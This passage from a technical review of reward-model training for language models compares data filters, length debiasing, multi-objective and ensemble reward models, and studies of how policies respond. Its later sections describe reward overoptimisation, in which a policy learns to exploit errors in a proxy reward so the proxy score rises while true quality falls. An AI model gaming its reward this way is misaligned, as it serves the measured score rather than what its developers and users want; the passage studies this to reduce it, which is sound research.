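Training two 3-billion-parameter models this way took 2.2 times as long as training one, and used 2.6 times the computation and twice the memory. A single 7-billion-parameter model required roughly the same resources to train and reached 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 77.2% for the smaller model trained with filtering. Developers use only one of the two models afterwards, so scoring responses needs no extra resources.

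### Selecting pairs by the size of their gap

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler filter. They train a reward model on all the data and measure the size of each pair's score gap, which they call its Preference Difference. They then train a new model on the pairs with the widest gaps.

Lin and colleagues' filter removes pairs whose two responses get similar scores, regardless of which one scores higher. If the rejected response scores two points higher than the chosen one, the pair has a Preference Difference of 2 and stays in the data. Collaborative Reward Modeling would probably discard that pair, because it filters out pairs whose scores contradict the label.

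They start from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If a share p of annotators would choose the labelled response, using one label instead of the true split changes the loss by (1 − p)Δ. Estimating p by repeated labelling would be expensive, since by their calculation it takes 97 annotations to estimate an even split to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. They conclude that developers should choose pairs on which p is high and consistent, and use the score gap as a sign of p.

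The derivation treats p and Δ as unrelated, even though the method uses one to estimate the other. If the model is accurate, p equals σ(Δ), and the change in the loss is Δ/(1 + e^Δ). That change is zero for a tied pair, peaks at 0.28 when Δ is about 1.3, and then shrinks. By this measure, the pairs closest to a tie do the least harm, so the theory doesn't explain why removing them should help.

The evidence that the gap reflects agreement is better. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the widest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on more than half and agreed with 83% of the labels.

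Lin and colleagues then trained reward models on between 40% and 100% of the data, keeping the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. Actual accuracy on held-out pairs was similar throughout, but "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy implied by the model's score gaps, improved. If calibrated accuracy rises while actual accuracy does not, the score gaps have widened and the model may have become overconfident.

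The clearest gains were in policies trained with the reward models. These are the shares of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen one:

| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B v2 | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

For each base model, the researchers chose the subset size that scored best on the test itself, which exaggerates the gains. They chose the size of the random subsets the same way, but those still scored 6 to 9 points lower. The best subsets chosen by gap contained 40% to 60% of the data. Performance tended to fall when subsets contained less than about half the data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the model learning too simple a preference. This is a particular risk with mixed data, because close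 calls may be the only pairs that show how much weight one criterion should have against another. The method also requires training the reward model twice.

### Breaking the link between length and reward

Neither filter aims at a particular bias. Two methods from 2024 target length and similar features directly. RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues) adds pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response written for another prompt. Suppose response A answers one prompt and response B answers another. The added data label A as better for the first prompt and B as better for the second. If a model scores only length, it gives these two pairs gaps of g and −g, with a total loss of

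−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)

which is lowest when g is zero. The added pairs therefore favour a model that reads the prompt and penalise one that scores length alone.

The added pairs don't remove every reason to reward length. A model can fit them by giving on-topic responses a large bonus, and still use length to choose between two on-topic responses. Singhal and colleagues added similar mismatched pairs, which reduced the correlation between length and score but left it well above zero. The added pairs also don't teach the model to tell correct answers from wrong ones, because a wrong answer can be on topic.

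ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) puts two scoring layers on one network. Training fits the two layers together to the preference labels, while making one layer's scores correlate with length and keeping the other's uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length layer. This targets length more directly than mismatched pairs do. But if longer answers are better because they are more complete, a score uncorrelated with length has to undervalue completeness or offset it in some other way.

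### Starting from a model trained on forum votes

A different starting point can help without any change to the loss or the labels. Wang and colleagues used WorldPM as the starting point for reward models trained on three smaller datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs, labelled by expert annotators), UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs) and RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs). For comparison, they trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models on the same datasets. All runs lasted at least two epochs, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

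The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from starting with WorldPM. The objective column covers eight tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the adversarial column covers three tests with misleading or flawed responses. All the underlying accuracies are adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, objective | 7B, adversarial | 72B, objective | 72B, adversarial |
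|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | +2.6 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | +2.1 | +1.4 | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The benefit shrank as the fine-tuning dataset grew. Some of the largest gains came from the 72B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 69.3% on RM-Bench's code section and from 69.9% to 77.2% on a mathematics test. Wang and colleagues report these increases of 8.5 and 7.3 percentage points as relative gains of 14% and 10%.

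Size may not be the only reason for the trend, because the three datasets also differ in labels, prompts and quality. The researchers mention RLHFlow's high quality as well as its scale. Training on random samples of 7,000 and 100,000 RLHFlow pairs would separate the effect of size from these other differences. A small dataset doesn't cover every criterion, so some of HelpSteer2's gains probably come from abilities that WorldPM had already learned and that the expert labels hardly covered.

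Fine-tuning can undo some of the earlier training. WorldPM became less accurate on chat answers with inserted factual errors after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned 72B models scored between 79% and 86% on that test whether or not they had started from WorldPM. Fine-tuning could therefore give a developer who cares most about factual accuracy a worse model on that test, even if the model matches the new annotators' preferences better.

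Wang and colleagues also trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not, and used them to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Scaling every score by the same factor therefore doesn't change the normalised rewards, so a uniform widening of score gaps can't explain the results.

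The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward model did better on all eight benchmarks. On the company's internal tests, its score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on code, 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, 61.2 to 66.2 on instruction following, 60.1 to 62.4 on mathematics and 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. On the public benchmarks, its Arena Hard score rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while its AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores rose only slightly. The comparison used one policy for each reward model, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

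The first stage of training, which covers about 30 billion tokens, takes the most compute. A developer who can download a suitable checkpoint can skip this stage and still use any of the changed losses or filters in the second.

### Which trials measured steadiness

None of the trials with detailed results tested stability directly. A direct test would train each version of a reward model with several random seeds, test checkpoints from the same training steps on the same pairs, and compare how much accuracy varied between seeds and between checkpoints.

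The HAF-RM comparison used one seed. The researchers evaluated the model after every 2.5% of training and reported the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so the final accuracies don't show whether accuracy fluctuated during training. They also plotted training curves for different values of α. These mainly show faster overfitting, which makes the choice of checkpoint more important.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the loss on individual pairs varied between epochs, but they used this to classify the pairs and didn't report whether their method reduced the variation. The difference between the two models in each run gives a rough idea of the remaining spread. With no flipped labels in HH-RLHF, they scored 76.4% and 77.6% on RewardBench, and 63.1% and 65.8% on RM-Bench. The ordinary reward model scored 60.9% on RM-Bench, so the gap between the two models (2.7 points) was larger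 than the weaker one's advantage over ordinary training (2.2 points). The two models are not independent, because each chose the other's training pairs, and separate runs could differ by more.

Lin and colleagues repeated their trial on three base models and showed that the benefit isn't specific to one of them, but they don't report how much the results vary between seeds. Their results with random subsets suggest that this variation could be large. With Mistral-7B, a policy based on a random 60% of the data scored 4.5 points higher than one based on all of it. There is no obvious reason why discarding pairs at random should help, so at least some of that difference is probably due to chance.

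Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning from WorldPM checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Average accuracy on the objective tests improved most consistently with longer-trained checkpoints, while results judged by people or language models fluctuated substantially from one checkpoint to the next. These differences between checkpoints don't show whether accuracy was any steadier within a fine-tuning run.

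## Trials of separate scores, experts and averaged models

When criteria conflict, a reward model with a single output must trade them off within one score. Developers can avoid this by training a separate model or output for each criterion. They can also combine several models trained on the same data, which reduces random errors but does not separate the criteria. Training a policy still requires one reward per response, so all of these methods include a rule for combining scores.

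### Llama 2's helpfulness and safety models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 because it expected a single model to struggle with both. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one model would have to choose the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. Annotators followed separate guidelines for the two criteria.

Meta trained both models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of safety comparisons and public data. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that the helpfulness data was especially useful for ranking pairs in which both responses were safe.

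| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but the safety model lost far more accuracy on helpfulness than the helpfulness model lost on safety. The small share of helpfulness data in the safety model's training is a likely reason.

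The safety model's advantage was larger on clear cases. When annotators had marked the chosen response "significantly better" on safety, the safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data, so it doesn't show that two models were better than one.

To train the policy, Meta combined the two scores, which both lie between 0 and 1, with a simple rule:

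reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardised it. On its safety test set, 55% of unsafe responses scored below the threshold, and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe. The threshold would therefore wrongly flag about 7 safe responses for every 100 unsafe ones in the set. The tags on risky prompts provide a second safeguard.

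The rule never adds the two scores together, so a high helpfulness score can't make up for a low safety score. But near the threshold, a small fluctuation in the safety model's score can cause a large change in the reward. For example, if a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety, its reward before standardising is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If the safety score falls to 0.14, the reward drops to log(0.14/0.86) = −1.8.

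### Safe RLHF's reward and cost models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also train two models, but they collect helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pairs of responses. Crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe or unsafe. They then rank the two responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so the crowdworker doesn't have to decide which criterion matters more.

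The helpfulness labels train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harmlessness labels train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ the cost of the other. The value of s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The last two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose both responses are unsafe. Costs of 3 and 1 have the same gap as costs of −1 and −3, so the Bradley-Terry term is the same for both pairs. The other two terms add 0.36 to the loss for the first pair and 4.36 for the second.

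With a meaningful zero, developers can put a limit on the cost. Policy training maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if there is room to spare, λ falls. Developers therefore choose how much harm to allow on average, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses. For example, three responses with a cost of −3 and one harmful response with a cost of 5 average −1, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained policy will meet the limit.

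In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), annotators gave each pair of responses an overall label and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained with the separate labels were more helpful and more harmless than those trained with the overall labels. However, the study used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the overall ones, so the training method could also have contributed to the improvement.

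### ArmoRM's attributes and weights

A single network with several outputs takes less compute to run than several models. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. A small second network, called the gate, takes the prompt's internal representation as input and assigns each attribute a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

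The researchers rescaled the ratings from eight datasets to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate when the judges differed. For example, human annotators rated correctness in one dataset, while GPT-4 rated truthfulness in another under different instructions. Combining these ratings into a single score would have averaged the two standards.

The researchers started from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze its network and used linear regression to predict the ratings. Each attribute has its own solution, so adding ratings for code style, for example, can't change the verbosity score. The regression also has no random seeds or checkpoints that could cause fluctuations. However, it can use only distinctions that the frozen network already represents.

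To illustrate how the weights work, suppose one response to a prompt is correct and brief, and is rated 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for verbosity. Another is more detailed but contains a mistake, and is rated 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity.

| Prompt | Weight on correctness | Weight on verbosity | Score of brief response | Score of detailed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
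| Request for a long story | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The order reverses when the weight on correctness falls below two-thirds. The benefit comes from letting the weights vary with the prompt. With fixed weights, the total would be no more flexible than a single linear output, because a weighted sum of linear outputs is also linear.

ArmoRM treats verbosity differently from this example. Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They chose the multiples so that the adjusted scores had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. If the multiple for correctness were 0.5, the brief response's correctness score would fall from 0.9 to 0.75 and the detailed response's from 0.6 to 0.15, doubling the gap between them. Like other corrections for length, this can undervalue completeness. The adjusted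 scores may also still correlate with verbosity on individual tasks.

The researchers trained the gate on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. These are the RewardBench results for ArmoRM and the model it started from:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
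| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

Both models have the same internal representations, so the original network must already have contained information that its single score reflected poorly. The largest gains were in reasoning and hard chat, which is encouraging for factual correctness.

It is less clear that separate scores produced the gains, because ArmoRM also learned from new ratings and new preference pairs, including 80,000 pairs from a mathematics dataset. Training one new output layer on the same pairs, with the network still frozen, would show how much the extra data contributed.

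*reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with a single-score Skywork model by tracking the score gap through their 32 layers. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, whatever quality the pairs tested. ArmoRM reached that point earlier on average, with much more variation between pairs. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's separate objectives. But nearly all of ArmoRM's network came from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so the difference may partly reflect how that model was trained. Running the same test on the Bradley-Terry model would help separate the two explanations.

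### Ratings compared with pairs

ArmoRM's ratings and preference pairs came from different datasets, which makes it hard to compare the two kinds of label. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, then said which response they preferred and how strongly. The researchers used 6,766 pairs to train models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

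| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Pairs, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairs | 93.7 |

Predicting five attributes gave no overall advantage over predicting helpfulness alone. RewardBench scores in this range have a standard error of about half a point, so the two results are close to a tie. The five-attribute model scored slightly higher on hard chat (85.5 compared with 84.2) and slightly lower on the other sections. Separate scores may have been less useful here than in ArmoRM because all the ratings came from one annotation project with consistent instructions.

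The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as including extra copies of the pairs with strong preferences, whereas a margin requires a wider score gap. In the earlier 60/40 example, suppose the correctness labels have a strength of 1 and the style labels a strength of 3. The best gap becomes log(60/120) = −0.69, so the polished wrong response scores higher. As with margins, annotators have to use the scale in the same way as each other.

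Pairwise preferences and ratings also contain partly different information. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated with preferences at 0.90, but preferences record finer differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. Ratings use a fixed scale, on which 4 means perfectly helpful, whereas the best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A fixed scale makes it easier to combine criteria, because a developer can tell what a one-point difference means.

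### Telling the model which criterion applies

A reward model can also keep one output and take the criterion as an extra input. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a conditional reward model of this kind, which Shanghai AI Laboratory used for its InternLM2 language models. The model is given a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference, so it can rank the same two responses in opposite orders under different prompts. The report found that accuracy was higher with these prompts than without them.

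The method needs no new preference labels if developers know where each pair came from, but someone has to choose the system prompt when the model is in use. A medical leaflet, for example, should be both accurate and readable, and choosing one criterion doesn't determine how much the other should count.

*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) lets the prompt select several criteria at once. Its reward model has separate outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and each output sorts responses into levels. During policy training, tags in the prompt specify which criteria matter and what level to aim for. The researchers remove the tags before passing the prompt to the reward model and use them to decide which outputs count towards the reward. They standardise each output first so that no criterion dominates because of its scale.

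Finer control made the reward model less reliable. The 72-billion-parameter version identified the right level 96% of the time with the coarsest set of levels, but only 38% of the time with the finest. The researchers report that even the less accurate models improved policies, but a user who asks for a precise level of honesty may not get it.

### DMoERM's experts

Quan found that mixing writing tasks lowered accuracy and designed DMoERM to separate both the tasks and the qualities that matter within each task. It scores a response in three stages:

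1. A small classifier, the router, assigns the request to one of five tasks: text creation, roleplay, chitchat, objective questions or subjective questions.
2. Five or six experts for that task assess the response. Each expert specialises in one quality. For roleplay, the qualities include empathy, conversational sense and richness of content.
3. A small network, the combiner, takes the experts' internal representations and produces one score.

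To build the system for a task, Quan first trained a reward model on 60% of the task's human preference pairs. On roleplay, the reward model's test accuracy levelled off at 56%.

Quan then had Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, judge the pairs on each quality. To reduce bias from the order of the responses, Quan asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and kept only the consistent answers. Quan used these labels to train the experts, which are small add-ons to the reward model (LoRA adapters). On held-out pairs, the roleplay experts agreed with 80–86% of the labels for their own quality.

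Finally, Quan froze the experts and trained the combiner on the remaining 40% of the human pairs. Test accuracy on roleplay rose to a peak of 68%.

The 12-point gain is large, but the experts may not account for all of it. The finished system was trained on all the human pairs instead of 60% of them, and it also used Ernie Bot's labels. A single model trained on the human pairs and Ernie Bot's overall preferences would be a fairer comparison. The 68% is also the highest point on the test curve, so it may be slightly too high.

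A version with experts but no router came second in Quan's comparison, ahead of several kinds of ensemble. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from separating the qualities, even without separating the tasks.

Splitting the judgement into separate scores can help human annotators too. In a small experiment on text creation, annotators who scored five qualities before choosing a response agreed with one another more often. Quan estimates that this scoring raises agreement by 5 percentage points and slows annotators by only about 10%. A developer could use the extra step to improve the labels without building any experts.

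A router can also learn its own divisions instead of using named tasks. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots, using preference labels from crowdsourced annotators. Its router sets the weight given to each of four experts, and a penalty discourages the router from relying on the same expert every time. The method had the best average result in all three groups of tasks, but not the best result on every task, and the findings may not carry over to language.

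Routing doesn't help when the model can't tell which criterion is behind a preference. PrefMoE's router receives the robot's behaviour but not the annotator's identity, so it can't distinguish between two annotators who disagree about the same pair. ArmoRM and DMoERM have the same limitation.

### Ensembles of reward models

Models trained on the same data can make different mistakes, and an ensemble uses those differences to find unreliable scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trains five reward models with different random seeds and compares three ways to combine them. In this invented example, one of the five models greatly overrates response A:

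| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks A higher because of one faulty score. The other two rules rank B higher because they penalise disagreement, directly or indirectly. They can also reject a good response that only one model scores too low.

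A larger reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved quality over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with a small penalty for diverging from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

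One model supplied all the labels in these experiments, so the labels contain random errors but don't reflect conflicting criteria. In the 60/40 example, all five models would tend towards the same compromise, and their agreement would not show that the compromise was good.

Shared errors also limit how much averaging can steady the scores. If each model's error has variance v and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of a five-model average has variance

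v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/5)

With independent errors, averaging reduces the typical error by 55%. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces it by only 8%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores once a policy's responses moved away from that data. Two runs with similar accuracy on held-out pairs may therefore have learned different preferences. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, perhaps because separate pretraining makes their errors less similar. But even these ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because all their members shared some mistakes.

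### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five models has to score every response five times. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works because the models start from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning usually leaves their weights close enough that the average still functions.

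The researchers also argue that averaging weights removes more memorised noise than averaging scores, because useful features tend to appear in every run, while the details a model uses to memorise a wrong label vary between runs.

For example, suppose the first layer of a simplified two-layer network detects a feature with strength 1 and the second layer gives it a weight of 1, so the feature contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the score. If only one of five models has learned the feature and the others have a value of zero for it in both layers, averaging the scores reduces its contribution to 1/5. Averaging the weights reduces the value in each layer to 1/5, so the contribution falls to 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. A feature that all five models learned in the same way keeps its full contribution under both methods.

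Averaging could also weaken a legitimate minority criterion that only some of the runs learned. It would preserve a criterion that every run learned, along with any bias towards length or formatting that the runs shared.

### Costs and control over the balance

The methods differ in the labels they need, the cost of scoring a response and who decides how much each criterion counts.

| Method | Labels needed beyond ordinary pairs | What runs to score a response | What sets the balance |
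|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Criterion of each pair, tags on risky prompts | Two models | Developers' threshold and tags |
| Safe RLHF | Two rankings per pair, safety label per response | Two models | Developers' limit on average cost |
| ArmoRM | Ratings of attributes | One model and a small gate | Gate trained on overall preferences |
| InternLM2 | Kind of preference for each pair | One model | System prompt |
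| MOSLIM | Level of each criterion | One model | Tags in the user's prompt |
| DMoERM | Preferences on each quality | Router, five or six experts and a combiner | Combiner trained on overall preferences |
| Ensemble | None | Several models, often five | Compromise in the training data |
| WARM | None | One model | Compromise in the training data |

ArmoRM takes little compute to train if a suitable reward model already exists. The researchers ran the regression on a CPU and trained the gate on a single GPU. DMoERM takes much more compute. Training the experts and combiner for one task took about 80 GPU-hours, roughly eight times as long as training a single reward model, and Ernie Bot's labels cost about $3,000 in total.

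Learning the weights from overall preferences can bring back the original problem. If annotators often prefer polished errors, ArmoRM's gate can learn to give correctness a low weight, even when the correctness ratings are accurate. The mixture of data also matters, since UltraFeedback supplied 340,000 of the gate's training pairs and HH-RLHF only 157,000. But a developer can inspect the weights for a particular prompt and retrain the gate without changing the attribute scores.

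Llama 2 and Safe RLHF make the developers' choice explicit, as a threshold or a limit. That suits safety, where a developer may want a minimum standard that no amount of helpfulness can override. Tags let the user choose, which makes sense for length or tone. They are less suitable for harmlessness, because the users who most need restraining are also the most likely to lower that setting.

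## Evidence from trained policies and a deployed system

Developers want accurate reward models because they expect them to lead to better policies. Several teams have tested this by using many reward models to select a policy's responses or train the policy, then comparing the results with the models' accuracy. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses change as it trains, much less reliably.

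### How overoptimisation develops

Measuring overoptimisation with human labels is expensive because people would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

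The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means an earlier decline. In best-of-N sampling the divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gains are:

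| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Simple random errors would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise on average by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score, or by half if the variances were equal. Since the gold score fell, either the noise had a different distribution or the proxies made systematic errors, such as overrating a kind of response that the policy could learn to write.

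More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training for one epoch on four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training for four epochs on the original data made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. Later ensemble experiments showed no such link, but the models' losses differed only slightly.

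The gold model supplied all the labels and always chose the response it scored higher. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without label noise or conflicting criteria, but these experiments don't show how much mixing criteria would add to it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. The gain it predicts is roughly proportional to

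√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 10%. The formula treats all comparisons as the same kind of evidence, so it can't estimate the value of a new source that covers a missing criterion.

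### Best-of-16 and PPO results in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran two studies of how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a policy's results. In the first, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected its highest-scoring response to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, so the scores accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.

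The factuality section correlated most strongly with these results, and the mathematics section predicted performance in mathematics and code well. The focus section, where Skywork data had its largest advantage, was less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests that skill directly.

The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation could be much lower among a few strong models. Best-of-16 also applies little optimisation, so the study provides little evidence about overoptimisation.

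In the second study, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies about as good as one trained by DPO on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may hide differences in how reliably the reward models produced good policies.

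Results dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different base models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were among the best on RewardBench 2 but often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this failure. Results also fell, but less, when a reward model had trained only on Skywork data and PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix.

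These results suggest that, in choosing a data mix, a few extra benchmark points matter less than whether the data resemble the policy's prompts and responses. Skywork data alone gave higher RewardBench 2 scores than Tulu data alone, but it was a poor choice for training a policy on Tulu prompts. The combined mix had the best average in the data-mix grid, and it should avoid the mismatch because it includes the Tulu data. But it might not improve the PPO results much, because Tulu data alone already put the reward model in the range where those results had levelled off.

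Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the prompts, but the responses may also have contributed. The Tulu mix includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy itself. A reward model trained only on Skywork data probably had far fewer examples of that policy's writing to learn from. Testing this would require varying the prompts and responses separately.

### Accurate rankings with small score gaps

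*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al.) explains why a more accurate reward model can make a policy improve more slowly. In reinforcement learning, the size of an update depends on how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. The researchers measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt.

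Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on the six pairs | | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | | 0.0005 | 0.13 |

In a simplified policy, each response has its own logit, a number whose exponential sets the response's relative probability. One training step changes each logit by

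step size × probability of the response × (score − average score)

With a step size of 4, the first step changes each response's logit by its score minus the average score. Model 1 raises the probability of A from 25% to 25.8% and the average true quality from 0.50 to 0.51. Model 2 raises the probability of A to 38.7% and the average true quality to 0.62, even though it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

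Rescaling the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does, would solve the problem in this example, and model 1 would then do slightly better than model 2. However, when a reward model can hardly distinguish the responses, rescaling also magnifies its errors. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so model 1 would always do at least as well as model 2.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten, however accurate the reward model is.

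They tested the theory with an experiment that also tested data mixing. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback pairs, replacing the responses to some prompts with ones written by the policy, Pythia-2.8B. ArmoRM supplied all the labels and served as the true reward. The researchers put the scores on a common scale before measuring their variance.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
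|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
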